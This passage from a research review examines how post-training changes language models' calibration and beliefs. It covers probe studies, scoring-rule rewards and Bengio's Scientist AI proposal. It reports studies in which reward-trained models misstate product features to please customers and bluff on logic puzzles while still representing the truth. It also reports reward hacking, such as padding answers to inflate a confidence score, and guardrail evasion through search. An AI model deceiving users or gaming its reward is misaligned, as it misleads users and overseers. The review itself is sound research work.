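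However, the stated frequencies could come from knowledge about the distribution, which the network might no longer use to predict text. A geographer, for example, could estimate how often web pages mention California without being a model of web pages. The stated frequencies are still evidence against a complete loss of the original distribution, but they don't show that the base model's own probabilities have survived.

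### What a probe reads

Researchers can also skip the answer and examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, built a simple probe from true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

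$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}.$$

This difference is the truth direction $t$. For a new statement with activations $h$, the probe computes $\sigma(h \cdot t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and classifies the statement as true if the result is above one half. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, 0.5) for false ones. The truth direction would be (2, 0). A new statement with activations (0.8, −3) would score $\sigma(1.6) = 0.83$, so the probe would classify it as true. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for true and false statements.

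To find out whether post-training changes this direction, they trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and applied it, unchanged, to the post-trained version. For each row below, they trained the probe on the other five sets of statements. The figures are the percentages of statements it classified correctly.

| Statements | Base probe on base model | Post-trained model's own probe | Base probe on post-trained model |
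|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the post-trained model as a probe made for that model. Adding the base probe's direction to the post-trained model's activations, or subtracting it, also moved answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as using that model's own direction.

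Du and colleagues looked for stored facts by patching. They ran a network on a true statement and a false one, then reran the false one with a single activation copied from the true run. If this moved the answer toward "true", that activation carried relevant information. The maps of which activations mattered were nearly identical in the base and post-trained Llama models, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model almost always worked when patched into the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. So post-training seems to have added new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable.

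Their method can detect a change when there is one. They used it to find a direction for refusing requests, and that direction did not carry over from the base model to the post-trained model. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

This is good evidence that knowledge of simple facts survives ordinary post-training, but much weaker evidence that calibration does. The statements were unambiguously true or false, whereas the flight forecast is a matter of degree. In the two-number example, doubling the length of the truth direction raises the probe's output from 0.83 to 0.96 without changing how the probe classifies any statement. So we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether a network that used to represent 30% still does.

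Du and colleagues studied confidence by examining entropy neurons, which adjust how spread out the output probabilities are without changing their order. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain why the models differ in confidence, and the cause remains unknown.

More generally, a probe can pick up anything that correlates with its label, and successful classification doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a signal about correct answers into a direction for steering the model. None consistently improved its answers to new questions, although the tests were small. The steering results for Llama suggest that it does use the information, at least for true-or-false questions.

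The meaning of a direction can also depend on the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model came to describe itself as a god during a scripted role play about chakras. Its factuality direction stayed roughly stable for general questions but reversed for questions about the role play, so factual answers to those questions registered as non-factual. When a probe fails after fine-tuning, the belief it measured may therefore still be there. *MENTIS* (2026), which compares models before and after preference training, accordingly uses "belief change" to mean a change in internal directions and does not claim that the model has revised a belief in the human sense.

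### Sales talk

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where saying something pleasant conflicts with the facts. A shopping assistant helps a customer who needs a feature such as a microwave's quick-start button. In the prompt, the researchers tell the assistant that the cheapest product has the feature, tell it that the product lacks the feature, or give no information either way. They compared Llama models before and after reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction. In the published examples, the models already answered like assistants before this training, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the reward.

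For Llama 3 8B, this is how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the prompt said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before tuning, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterward it was only 1.4 times as likely, so the customer could learn very little from the claim.

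To test whether tuning had also changed the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability of its first token as its "internal belief". Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute correlation between this probability and what the assistant claims. The index is near zero when claims follow beliefs and near one when the two are unrelated. Tuning raised it by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). They conclude that the model was more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

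The conclusion is plausible, but the index doesn't establish it. The index measures the correlation between beliefs and claims and never compares beliefs with the truth, so a model whose beliefs had turned to noise would also show a weaker correlation. The "internal belief" is also an answer from the tuned model, given to an examiner instead of a customer. If the two answers differ, the answer to the customer may misreport what the model represents, or the model may be predicting a salesperson's answer in one case and a test-taker's in the other.

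The model also didn't need to recall anything from pretraining when the prompt said that the feature was missing. Even after tuning, it denied the feature in 26% of those cases, compared with 1% when the product had it, so the information still had some effect on its answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a reward for satisfaction can make a model's claims diverge from what it has been told, but weaker evidence about forecasts that a model has to work out for itself.

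### Finding the truth behind a bluff

A newer experiment comes closer to distinguishing a hidden belief from a lost one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. The model could earn a reward for answering "derivable" without a proof, even when this was false. It could also answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow, but it earned a reward for this only if the list passed a check. When the reward for the unproved answer was high enough, the model learned to bluff.

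In the setting with two-step proofs, a linear probe fitted before this training could still identify the truth after the model's honesty had collapsed.

Because the probe was fixed in advance, it couldn't have adapted to a correlate of the truth that emerged during training. The puzzles also limit the use of superficial cues, because each underivable puzzle is a copy of a derivable one with a single element of one rule replaced, so both have the same facts, number of rules and length. The prompt didn't ask the model to play a different role after training, so a changed subject is a less natural explanation here than in the shop. This is the clearest case of a hidden belief among these experiments. But the answer to a logic puzzle is either true or false, and the reward favored answers that nobody could check rather than answers that were good news.

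### Retraining from the tuned weights

For graded probabilities, the best evidence comes from a less prominent experiment by Sorensen and colleagues. They normally apply Spectrum Tuning, their training on sources where answers vary, to a base model. They also applied it to models that had already been through post-training, and tested both versions on new sources. These are averages across models and tasks:

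| Model | Divergence from the real distribution | Distinct valid answers in 100 samples | Free-text loss (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 44.2 | 1.00 |
| Post-trained | 0.228 | 20.7 | 1.30 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 49.2 | 1.00 |
| Post-trained, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 45.2 | 1.05 |

For the middle column, every model received a description of the task and three examples. Even so, the post-trained models gave fewer than half as many distinct valid answers as the base models. After retraining, they gave slightly more such answers than the base models, and their divergence was the same as if they had never been post-trained.

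The retraining used about 39,000 sequences, far fewer than in pretraining, and the test data came from separate sources, so it can't have directly taught the models how people answer the new surveys. More likely, the models still had most of the relevant knowledge and learned to express it as a spread of probabilities again. This is evidence that the original beliefs were hidden rather than lost. It also counts against the pure changed-subject view, since a model that had only switched subjects should have needed a description and a few examples rather than more training.

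The tuned models may still have lost some of their original beliefs. Their loss on free text stayed about 5% higher than that of models retrained from base weights, and Li and colleagues also found that tuned models didn't match base models after further training on ordinary text. The gap could reflect lost knowledge about how people write, or a remaining habit that longer training would remove.

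Equal scores also don't prove that the original probabilities came back. A retrained model could match the average accuracy of its base version while making different errors. A more direct test would train a probe on the base model's activations to predict the model's own probabilities for thousands of uncertain events, such as flights in different weather. Researchers could then apply the probe to the tuned model without retraining it. If the probe gave the base model's 30% while the tuned model answered 76%, the original forecast would still be there. A different reading would be harder to interpret, because the forecast might have changed or might only be encoded in a direction that the probe doesn't read.

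## Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can train the same base model with different rewards to test whether calibration gets worse because beliefs and preferences share one distribution or because of what the developers rewarded. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't separate these two explanations.

### Rewarding confidence

Some experiments reward a language model for predicting its own text confidently, without using human preferences or an answer key. This is the closest experimental match to an agent that only minimizes surprisal. The papers present the method as a way to train reasoning without labels, so the comparison with the dark room is an extrapolation. It is also imperfect because a language model can't choose its prompts. The model can only make its own output more predictable, so its equivalent of the dark room would be giving the same answer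 to every prompt.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, measure confidence by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If "yes" and "no" were the only tokens, a 50/50 split would score 0 nats, 76/24 would score 0.16 and 99/1 would score 1.61. The score is the same whichever answer the model favors, and it doesn't depend on whether the flight leaves on time.

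Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. They sampled seven answers to each problem and trained the model to make the answers it was more confident in more likely. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on the correct answers. On a programming test, confidence training raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%.

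*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al., 2025) rewarded low entropy instead. Its seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did at least about as well as versions trained on 60,000 labeled examples. Reducing a larger model's entropy as it wrote, without changing its weights, also improved its answers to scientific programming problems, so the larger model must already have had the relevant knowledge.

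These gains make sense if confident answers are more often right, but sharpening discards uncertainty that a forecaster needs. Zhao and colleagues' training raised self-certainty for both right and wrong answers, yet self-certainty separated the two better than it did after training on correct answers. The model could still rank its answers by reliability, but its probabilities may not have been calibrated.

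### From formatting gains to collapse

The gains don't always last. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three confidence rewards, including the average log probability of the model's own output. Maximizing that reward is the same as minimizing the average surprisal of what the model writes. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, eventually falling below where it had started. These are the numbers of correct answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave on a test of 500 problems:

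| Training step | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in the wrong format | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The published totals for right and wrong answers at step 40 appear to be swapped, so the last figure is the sum of the two before it. By step 20 the model was following the format better but solving no more problems. By step 40 it was also using words such as "but" and "wait" about half as often. Zhang and colleagues think it had stopped reconsidering its first idea.

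They found that confidence rewards helped base models, which start with high entropy, but not instruction-tuned ones. When they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while one at 0.44 hardly did. A model with extensive mathematical training kept improving throughout. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), however, reports gains in instruction-tuned models from several families. The largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they didn't follow the instructions, which fits the formatting explanation. But models that already followed instructions well also made strong gains.

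The conflict with Zhao and colleagues is harder to explain, since both teams trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems with the same KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty training collapsed when a fixed copy of the base model scored the confidence. After about 100 steps, the model learned to raise its score by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers. Updating the scoring copy along with the model prevented this. Training with an entropy reward also collapsed in their tests, though it did not in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

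Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) asks whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and proposes rewarding comparisons between answers instead. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without labels succeeds, and notes that some reported gains may come from test questions in the training data.

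Collapse is what the mathematics of the objective would lead us to expect. If the reward is the log probability of the model's own output, expected reward minus the KL penalty becomes

$$(1-\beta)\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_0(y).$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, both terms are largest if the model puts all its probability on the base model's most likely output. In the flight example, the model would always answer "no", although three in ten flights leave on time. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005 and also divided the reward by the answer's length. The division changes the details, but a penalty that weak can't preserve the original odds.

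### Rewarding agreement

A model can also be rewarded for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At its peak, accuracy on separate competition problems had roughly doubled. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on correct answers.

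On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so its samples always agreed. This is the closest of these results to a dark room, but only the final answer had become predictable, because the model was rewarded only for agreement on it.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for agreeing with the majority drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. A model can also exploit this reward by giving the same answer to every problem, even when its reasoning is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers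 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Because the model still writes out the correct answer in its reasoning, this reward corrupted what it reports as its final answer without erasing its knowledge.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- Stopping early. They held back 1% of the problems, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked.
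- Fixing the labels. The base model voted on every problem once, before training, and those votes never changed. Training was stable and about as effective.
- Using easier problems. They kept only the third of the problems on which the model was most often right or agreed with itself most. Accuracy was still improving after three passes through them.

Experience can't revise the fixed labels, just as it can't revise the fixed prior in the dark room problem. Zhao and colleagues' fixed judge failed, but the labels seem to work because each specifies a particular answer, whereas irrelevant text can raise a confidence score. However, the base model's mistakes become permanent targets.

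*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes excluding the final answer from the update, so that training can change only the reasoning. It argues that the model could then produce a constant answer only by distorting its reasoning, which would incur a KL penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning. The model could still take this shortcut, so the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward for agreement.

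### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can instead base the reward on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score (the squared error of the stated probability, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0). If the true chance of an on-time departure is 0.3, a model that reports $q$ has an expected loss of

$$0.3(1-q)^2 + 0.7q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.3)^2.$$

The average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.42 for reporting the tuned model's 0.76, and 0.70 for reporting 1. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a model that answers "no" gets 0.7 on average whether its stated confidence is 70% or 100%, so the reward does nothing to stop that confidence from drifting.

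Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the flight example, "no" with 70% confidence earns 0.49 and "yes" with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

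The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. The log score has a similar problem even with the correctness term, because its penalties have no limit. If the best available answer is 60% likely to be right, giving it and reporting 60% confidence earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem if the correctness term has enough weight.

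They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They separately trained it on mathematics. They tested each trained model on the kind of question it was trained on and on unfamiliar datasets. "Error" in the table is the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Error, unfamiliar |
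|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Two-paragraph questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Two-paragraph questions, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

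Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, hurts calibration, but calibration error fell on familiar questions. It fell only because the model got more questions right. After this training on the two-paragraph questions, the error equaled the share of wrong answers (37% on familiar questions and 46% on unfamiliar ones), as it would for a model that always claimed 100% confidence.

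Adding the Brier loss lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than one percentage point. Changing the reward reduced error more than changing the prompt did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without this analysis, the Brier-trained model still had an error of 0.09 and needed fewer than half as many tokens. On unfamiliar questions, however, its error was still large, at 0.21, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

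This result is strong evidence that a bad reward causes much of the damage, because the base model and the data were the same. It is weaker evidence that one distribution can hold both a belief and a goal, because the model writes its forecast as a separate number. Damani and colleagues show that this number became calibrated, but they don't show that the answer's token probabilities did.

The protection would also fail if anything else in the reward depended on the stated number. Suppose graders like good news and add a bonus of 0.2 times the stated chance of an on-time departure. The report with the highest expected reward is then 0.40 instead of 0.30. A scoring rule also requires an observed outcome, such as whether the flight left on time, and many conversations don't provide one.

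### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Developers can try to correct a model's overconfidence after preference fine-tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model trained on pairs of answers comes to favor the preferred answer more strongly than people do. On a multiple-choice exam, the model then favors one of the options "A" to "D" too strongly as well.

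Xiao and colleagues distinguish two regimes using a threshold, which is the highest accuracy that any version of a model could have with no calibration error. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", which means it could in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it has some calibration error by definition. Nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real model, so they infer the regime from the results of training.

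For the calibratable regime, they fine-tune the model with log loss on the correct letters of 3,000 exam questions. This is training by a proper scoring rule, much like Centaur's training on human choices. A second method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. That raises accuracy so much that they consider the model non-calibratable, and they add a penalty for calibration error. Here are the results on other questions from the same exams:

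| Model | Error: before / temperature / first method / second method | Accuracy: before / first method / second method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.20 / 0.11 / 0.02 / 0.09 | 62% / 64% / 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 / 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.05 | 43% / 45% / 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 / 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.10 | 62% / 66% / 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 / 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.10 | 63% / 65% / 83% |

The first method improved calibration in all four models without reducing accuracy. It also mostly preserved the gains from preference fine-tuning. When GPT-4 compared replies from before and after the repair, it chose the repaired model's replies 46% to 62% of the time.

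Adjusting the temperature takes much less computation and produced much of the improvement. It also did better than the first method on the same exams when the error covered all four options rather than just the top one. The second method's accuracy gains of 17 to 23 percentage points shrank to between 2 and 8 points on a different exam, so most of the gain was specific to the training exams.

The trade-off between accuracy and calibration in the non-calibratable regime may be a limit of this kind of training rather than of forecasting. If the answers to which a model assigns 95% probability are right 70% of the time, we can lower that probability to 70% and divide the rest among the other options. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. Xiao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and left free-form answers to future work.

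### Rescaled rewards

Other repairs aim to restore variety, which the optimum under a KL penalty often lacks. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a good answer that the reference model finds likely and raise the reward of good answers that it finds less likely. Two answers become equally probable when

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_0(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)}.$$

If the reference model gives one correct proof 15 times the probability of another, and $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer proof needs an extra reward of 0.27 to become equally likely. Adding such rewards increased variety without reducing quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules. However, it discards the reference model's odds between good answers. If "yes" and "no" both counted as good answers about the flight, each would get 50%, however likely the reference model thought each was.

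*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for each outcome by how often the model produces it. Under idealized training, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled on one region, while training with the rescaled reward covered all four.

In theory, this could also produce calibrated answers, although the paper doesn't discuss forecasting. If graders reward correct predictions about the flight, "yes" earns 0.3 on average and "no" earns 0.7, so the model would say "yes" 30% of the time. If they reward good news instead, it would always say "yes". The practical version, built on GRPO, probably wouldn't produce calibrated answers. GRPO usually divides the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation, which cancels the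 rescaling when only one answer in the group can be right.

### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues used an older fix when they trained InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several standard tests, including ones of reading comprehension and translation. So during reinforcement learning they also trained it on pretraining text, rewarding it for giving that text high probability. This recovered much of the lost performance, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tests, and the extra text required more computation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward and still didn't fully restore performance. The tests measured how good the model's answers were, so they don't show whether its probabilities recovered.

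Mixing in text adds a log loss to the objective, which heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to something people actually write. But this doesn't fully protect a forecast when the reward and the text apply to the same prompt. In the flight example, with a weight of 0.5 on the log loss, the probability of "yes" still rises from 0.30 to 0.71, as it did with the reversed KL penalty. Mixing in text should work best when the model can distinguish continuing a document from answering a user.

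## Keeping the predictor and the goal separate

Developers could use separate networks for forecasting and answering by keeping the base model after fine-tuning. The base model would make the forecasts, and the tuned model would write the answers. The base model would still give the stormy-day flight a 30% chance of leaving on time, regardless of the tuned model's answers to passengers.

The base model is awkward to use for forecasting, though. It repeats common mistakes, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the percentages base models generate as text are badly calibrated. To get a good forecast, the user has to phrase the question so that the answer is a token whose probability they can read.

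### The ratio of two models

Direct preference optimization depends on two models, though only the tuned model writes the answers. It defines the reward through the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, so neither model contains the preferences on its own. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is also implicit and enters through the same reference model. Developers who may later want to separate the forecast from the preference therefore have to keep the reference model.

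The reference model is usually a base model that has already been trained to imitate example answers, and this training made calibration worse in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A developer who wants good forecasts should save the original base model as well.

The ratio also gives limited information about goals. It can show that graders prefer "yes" to "no" as a reply to one question, but not whether anyone prefers punctual flights to late ones. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how well their method generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with learning from an explicit reward.

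### Adding preferences during decoding

Other methods leave the base model's weights unchanged and apply the preference during decoding, when the model generates text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two kinds. One samples several complete answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If the base model outputs "yes" 30% of the time and the reward model scores "yes" higher, the best of four samples is "yes" 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$), the same rate as after fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.5$. The other kind adjusts the probability of each token before it is chosen.

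*Drift* (2025) explains how the adjustment can come from two small models, one tuned and one untuned. At each token, the method subtracts the untuned model's scores from the tuned model's and adds the difference to the large model's scores. Suppose the untuned small model gives "yes" a probability of 40% and the tuned one gives it 83%, a difference of 2 in log-odds. Adding 2 to the large model's log-odds raises its "yes" from 30% to 76%. Developers can also scale the difference without retraining. At half strength, the probability of "yes" is 54%, and at zero it returns to 30%. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that this approach is practical when a team has the resources to tune a small model but not a large one.

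Reward models usually score whole answers, but a decoder chooses one token at a time, so it needs an estimate of how each unfinished answer will score. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) trains a model with 82 million parameters to make these estimates for a model with 8 billion. When the large model had to write a story of exactly three sentences, the small one estimated the probability of each possible final score. The method applies the strength of the preference afterward, so the same estimates work for any strength.

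These methods aim for the same tilted distribution as fine-tuning, so their answers are no better as forecasts. Their advantage is that the original forecast is still available and developers can weaken the preference. However, they need extra computation for every answer; the method in *Drift*, for example, runs three models at each token.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a predictor that estimates what is true rather than what people would write. It would combine a model of the world with an inference machine that estimates the probability of an answer to any question, and it would have no persistent goals. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

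*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train this Predictor. Before training, software labels each record as a fact or a communication act. "The flight left at 9:05" can be a fact if an instrument recorded it. "The airline said the flight would leave on time" is a communication act, which is true if the airline said it. To explain why the airline said it, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that the flight would leave on time. If the airline promises punctuality in all weather, the promise should hardly affect this estimate. The training objective is lowest when the Predictor's probabilities match the Bayesian posterior implied by a broad prior and the records.

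The Predictor can estimate a probability directly or by averaging over possible explanations. Suppose there is a 60% chance of strong crosswinds, and the flight has a 10% chance of leaving on time in strong crosswinds and a 60% chance otherwise. The average is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, so the direct estimate should also be 30%. The training objective penalizes differences between the two estimates.

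Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven ordinary frontier models already have this consistency. Some questions were about a machine with one of three possible faults, and the models had to infer which fault it had from an inspection log. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean gap between the direct answer and the average was less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions.

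Bengio and colleagues expect averaging to make predictions more coherent and help them generalize, but it didn't reliably make these models more accurate. When the two answers conflicted strongly, the average tended to be closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer tended to be closer for Haiku and DeepSeek. However, none of these models had Scientist AI training.

Consistency also doesn't rule out optimism. A model that put the chance of crosswinds at 10%, and the chance of an on-time departure at 40% with them and 80% without, would get 76% by both routes even if 10% was too low. Even the two most consistent models had errors three to four times as large as the gap between their own answers.

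LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is a theoretical paper that proposes experiments to test its assumptions but gives no results. LawZero has also studied whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their activations, but that research doesn't test a trained Predictor. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the work would need a lot of engineering and more computing power over the next year or two. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale model would cost billions.

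### Choosing actions with a predictor

Critics have objected that it would be easy to turn a good predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. Bengio now plans something similar, and in his interview with 80,000 Hours he described an agent that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

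Defenders of predictors seem right that a predictor's single answer depends only on the evidence, even if people act on it. They contrast this with agents, which they say are dangerous because their outputs are selected for their effects. But using a predictor to search through many possible actions also selects for effects, and it selects for the predictor's mistakes as well. Suppose a predictor misclassifies 1% of harmful plans as safe. If its errors are independent, a search that tries 500 harmful plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one that is misclassified.

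Bengio raises this problem for a policy trained separately from the guardrail that checks its actions. In the planned solution, the Predictor would estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the same model would also serve as both agent and guardrail. Both ideas might help, but the reliability estimates will also have errors that a search could exploit.

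Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. Nobody can calculate either number directly. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. To illustrate, they suppose a guardrail would have to approve 10,000 harmful chatbot replies. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of making them all would be $10^{-20000}$. But a single bias, such as optimism about outcomes, could cause many errors in the same direction. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor.

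The Predictor also may not report everything its network represents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to make the agent honest, even if the feedback is perfect. The proof doesn't rule out a high probability of honesty, and Scientist AI doesn't train its Predictor as an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves this problem.

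### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor can influence the world without anyone using it to choose actions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

Suppose an airline sends a flight's crew home whenever the published chance of an on-time departure is below 50%. The flight leaves on time 20% of the time if the crew is sent home and 70% of the time if it isn't, so a forecast of either 20% or 70% would be correct if published. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would choose 20%, because its expected Brier loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. It would make delays more likely because that makes the outcome easier to predict, much like an agent that minimizes surprise by staying in a dark room.

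Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training the Predictor only on a fixed set of past records, so nothing that happens after it publishes a forecast can affect the same training run. The Predictor can still estimate what would happen if someone published a forecast of 20% or 70%. Separate code, called the Scaffold, then chooses which forecast to publish by explicit criteria, such as which one leads to less harm.

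So the forecast that passengers see depends partly on a preference, although either forecast would be accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of probabilities, so that the Scaffold no longer chooses which forecast to report.

### Comparison with other two-part theories

Classical decision theory also separates probability from utility, but its probabilities describe the consequences of actions. In preference optimization and decoding-time methods, the base model's probabilities describe its own words. These methods combine how likely the base model is to say "yes" with how much graders like that answer. An expected utility maximizer would consider what the answer leads to, such as a passenger missing a wedding. Scientist AI is closer to the classical theory because its Predictor estimates the outcome of an action and its Scaffold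 determines which outcomes count as good.

Its guardrail, though, withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, which isn't the same as maximizing expected utility. An increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%. An expected utility maximizer would treat the second increase as about 17 times as bad, and would weigh both against the benefits of publishing.

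Planning by expected free energy also keeps its forecast separate from its preferences, but it gives the agent a reason to seek information. Bengio and colleagues leave searching and tool use to the Scaffold. They say that if a learned component chooses the tools, it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effect on the world. That goal resembles seeking information without preferences, which often led Sajid and colleagues' frozen-lake agent into the hole, so the component would still need a guardrail.

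### Leakage through weights and data

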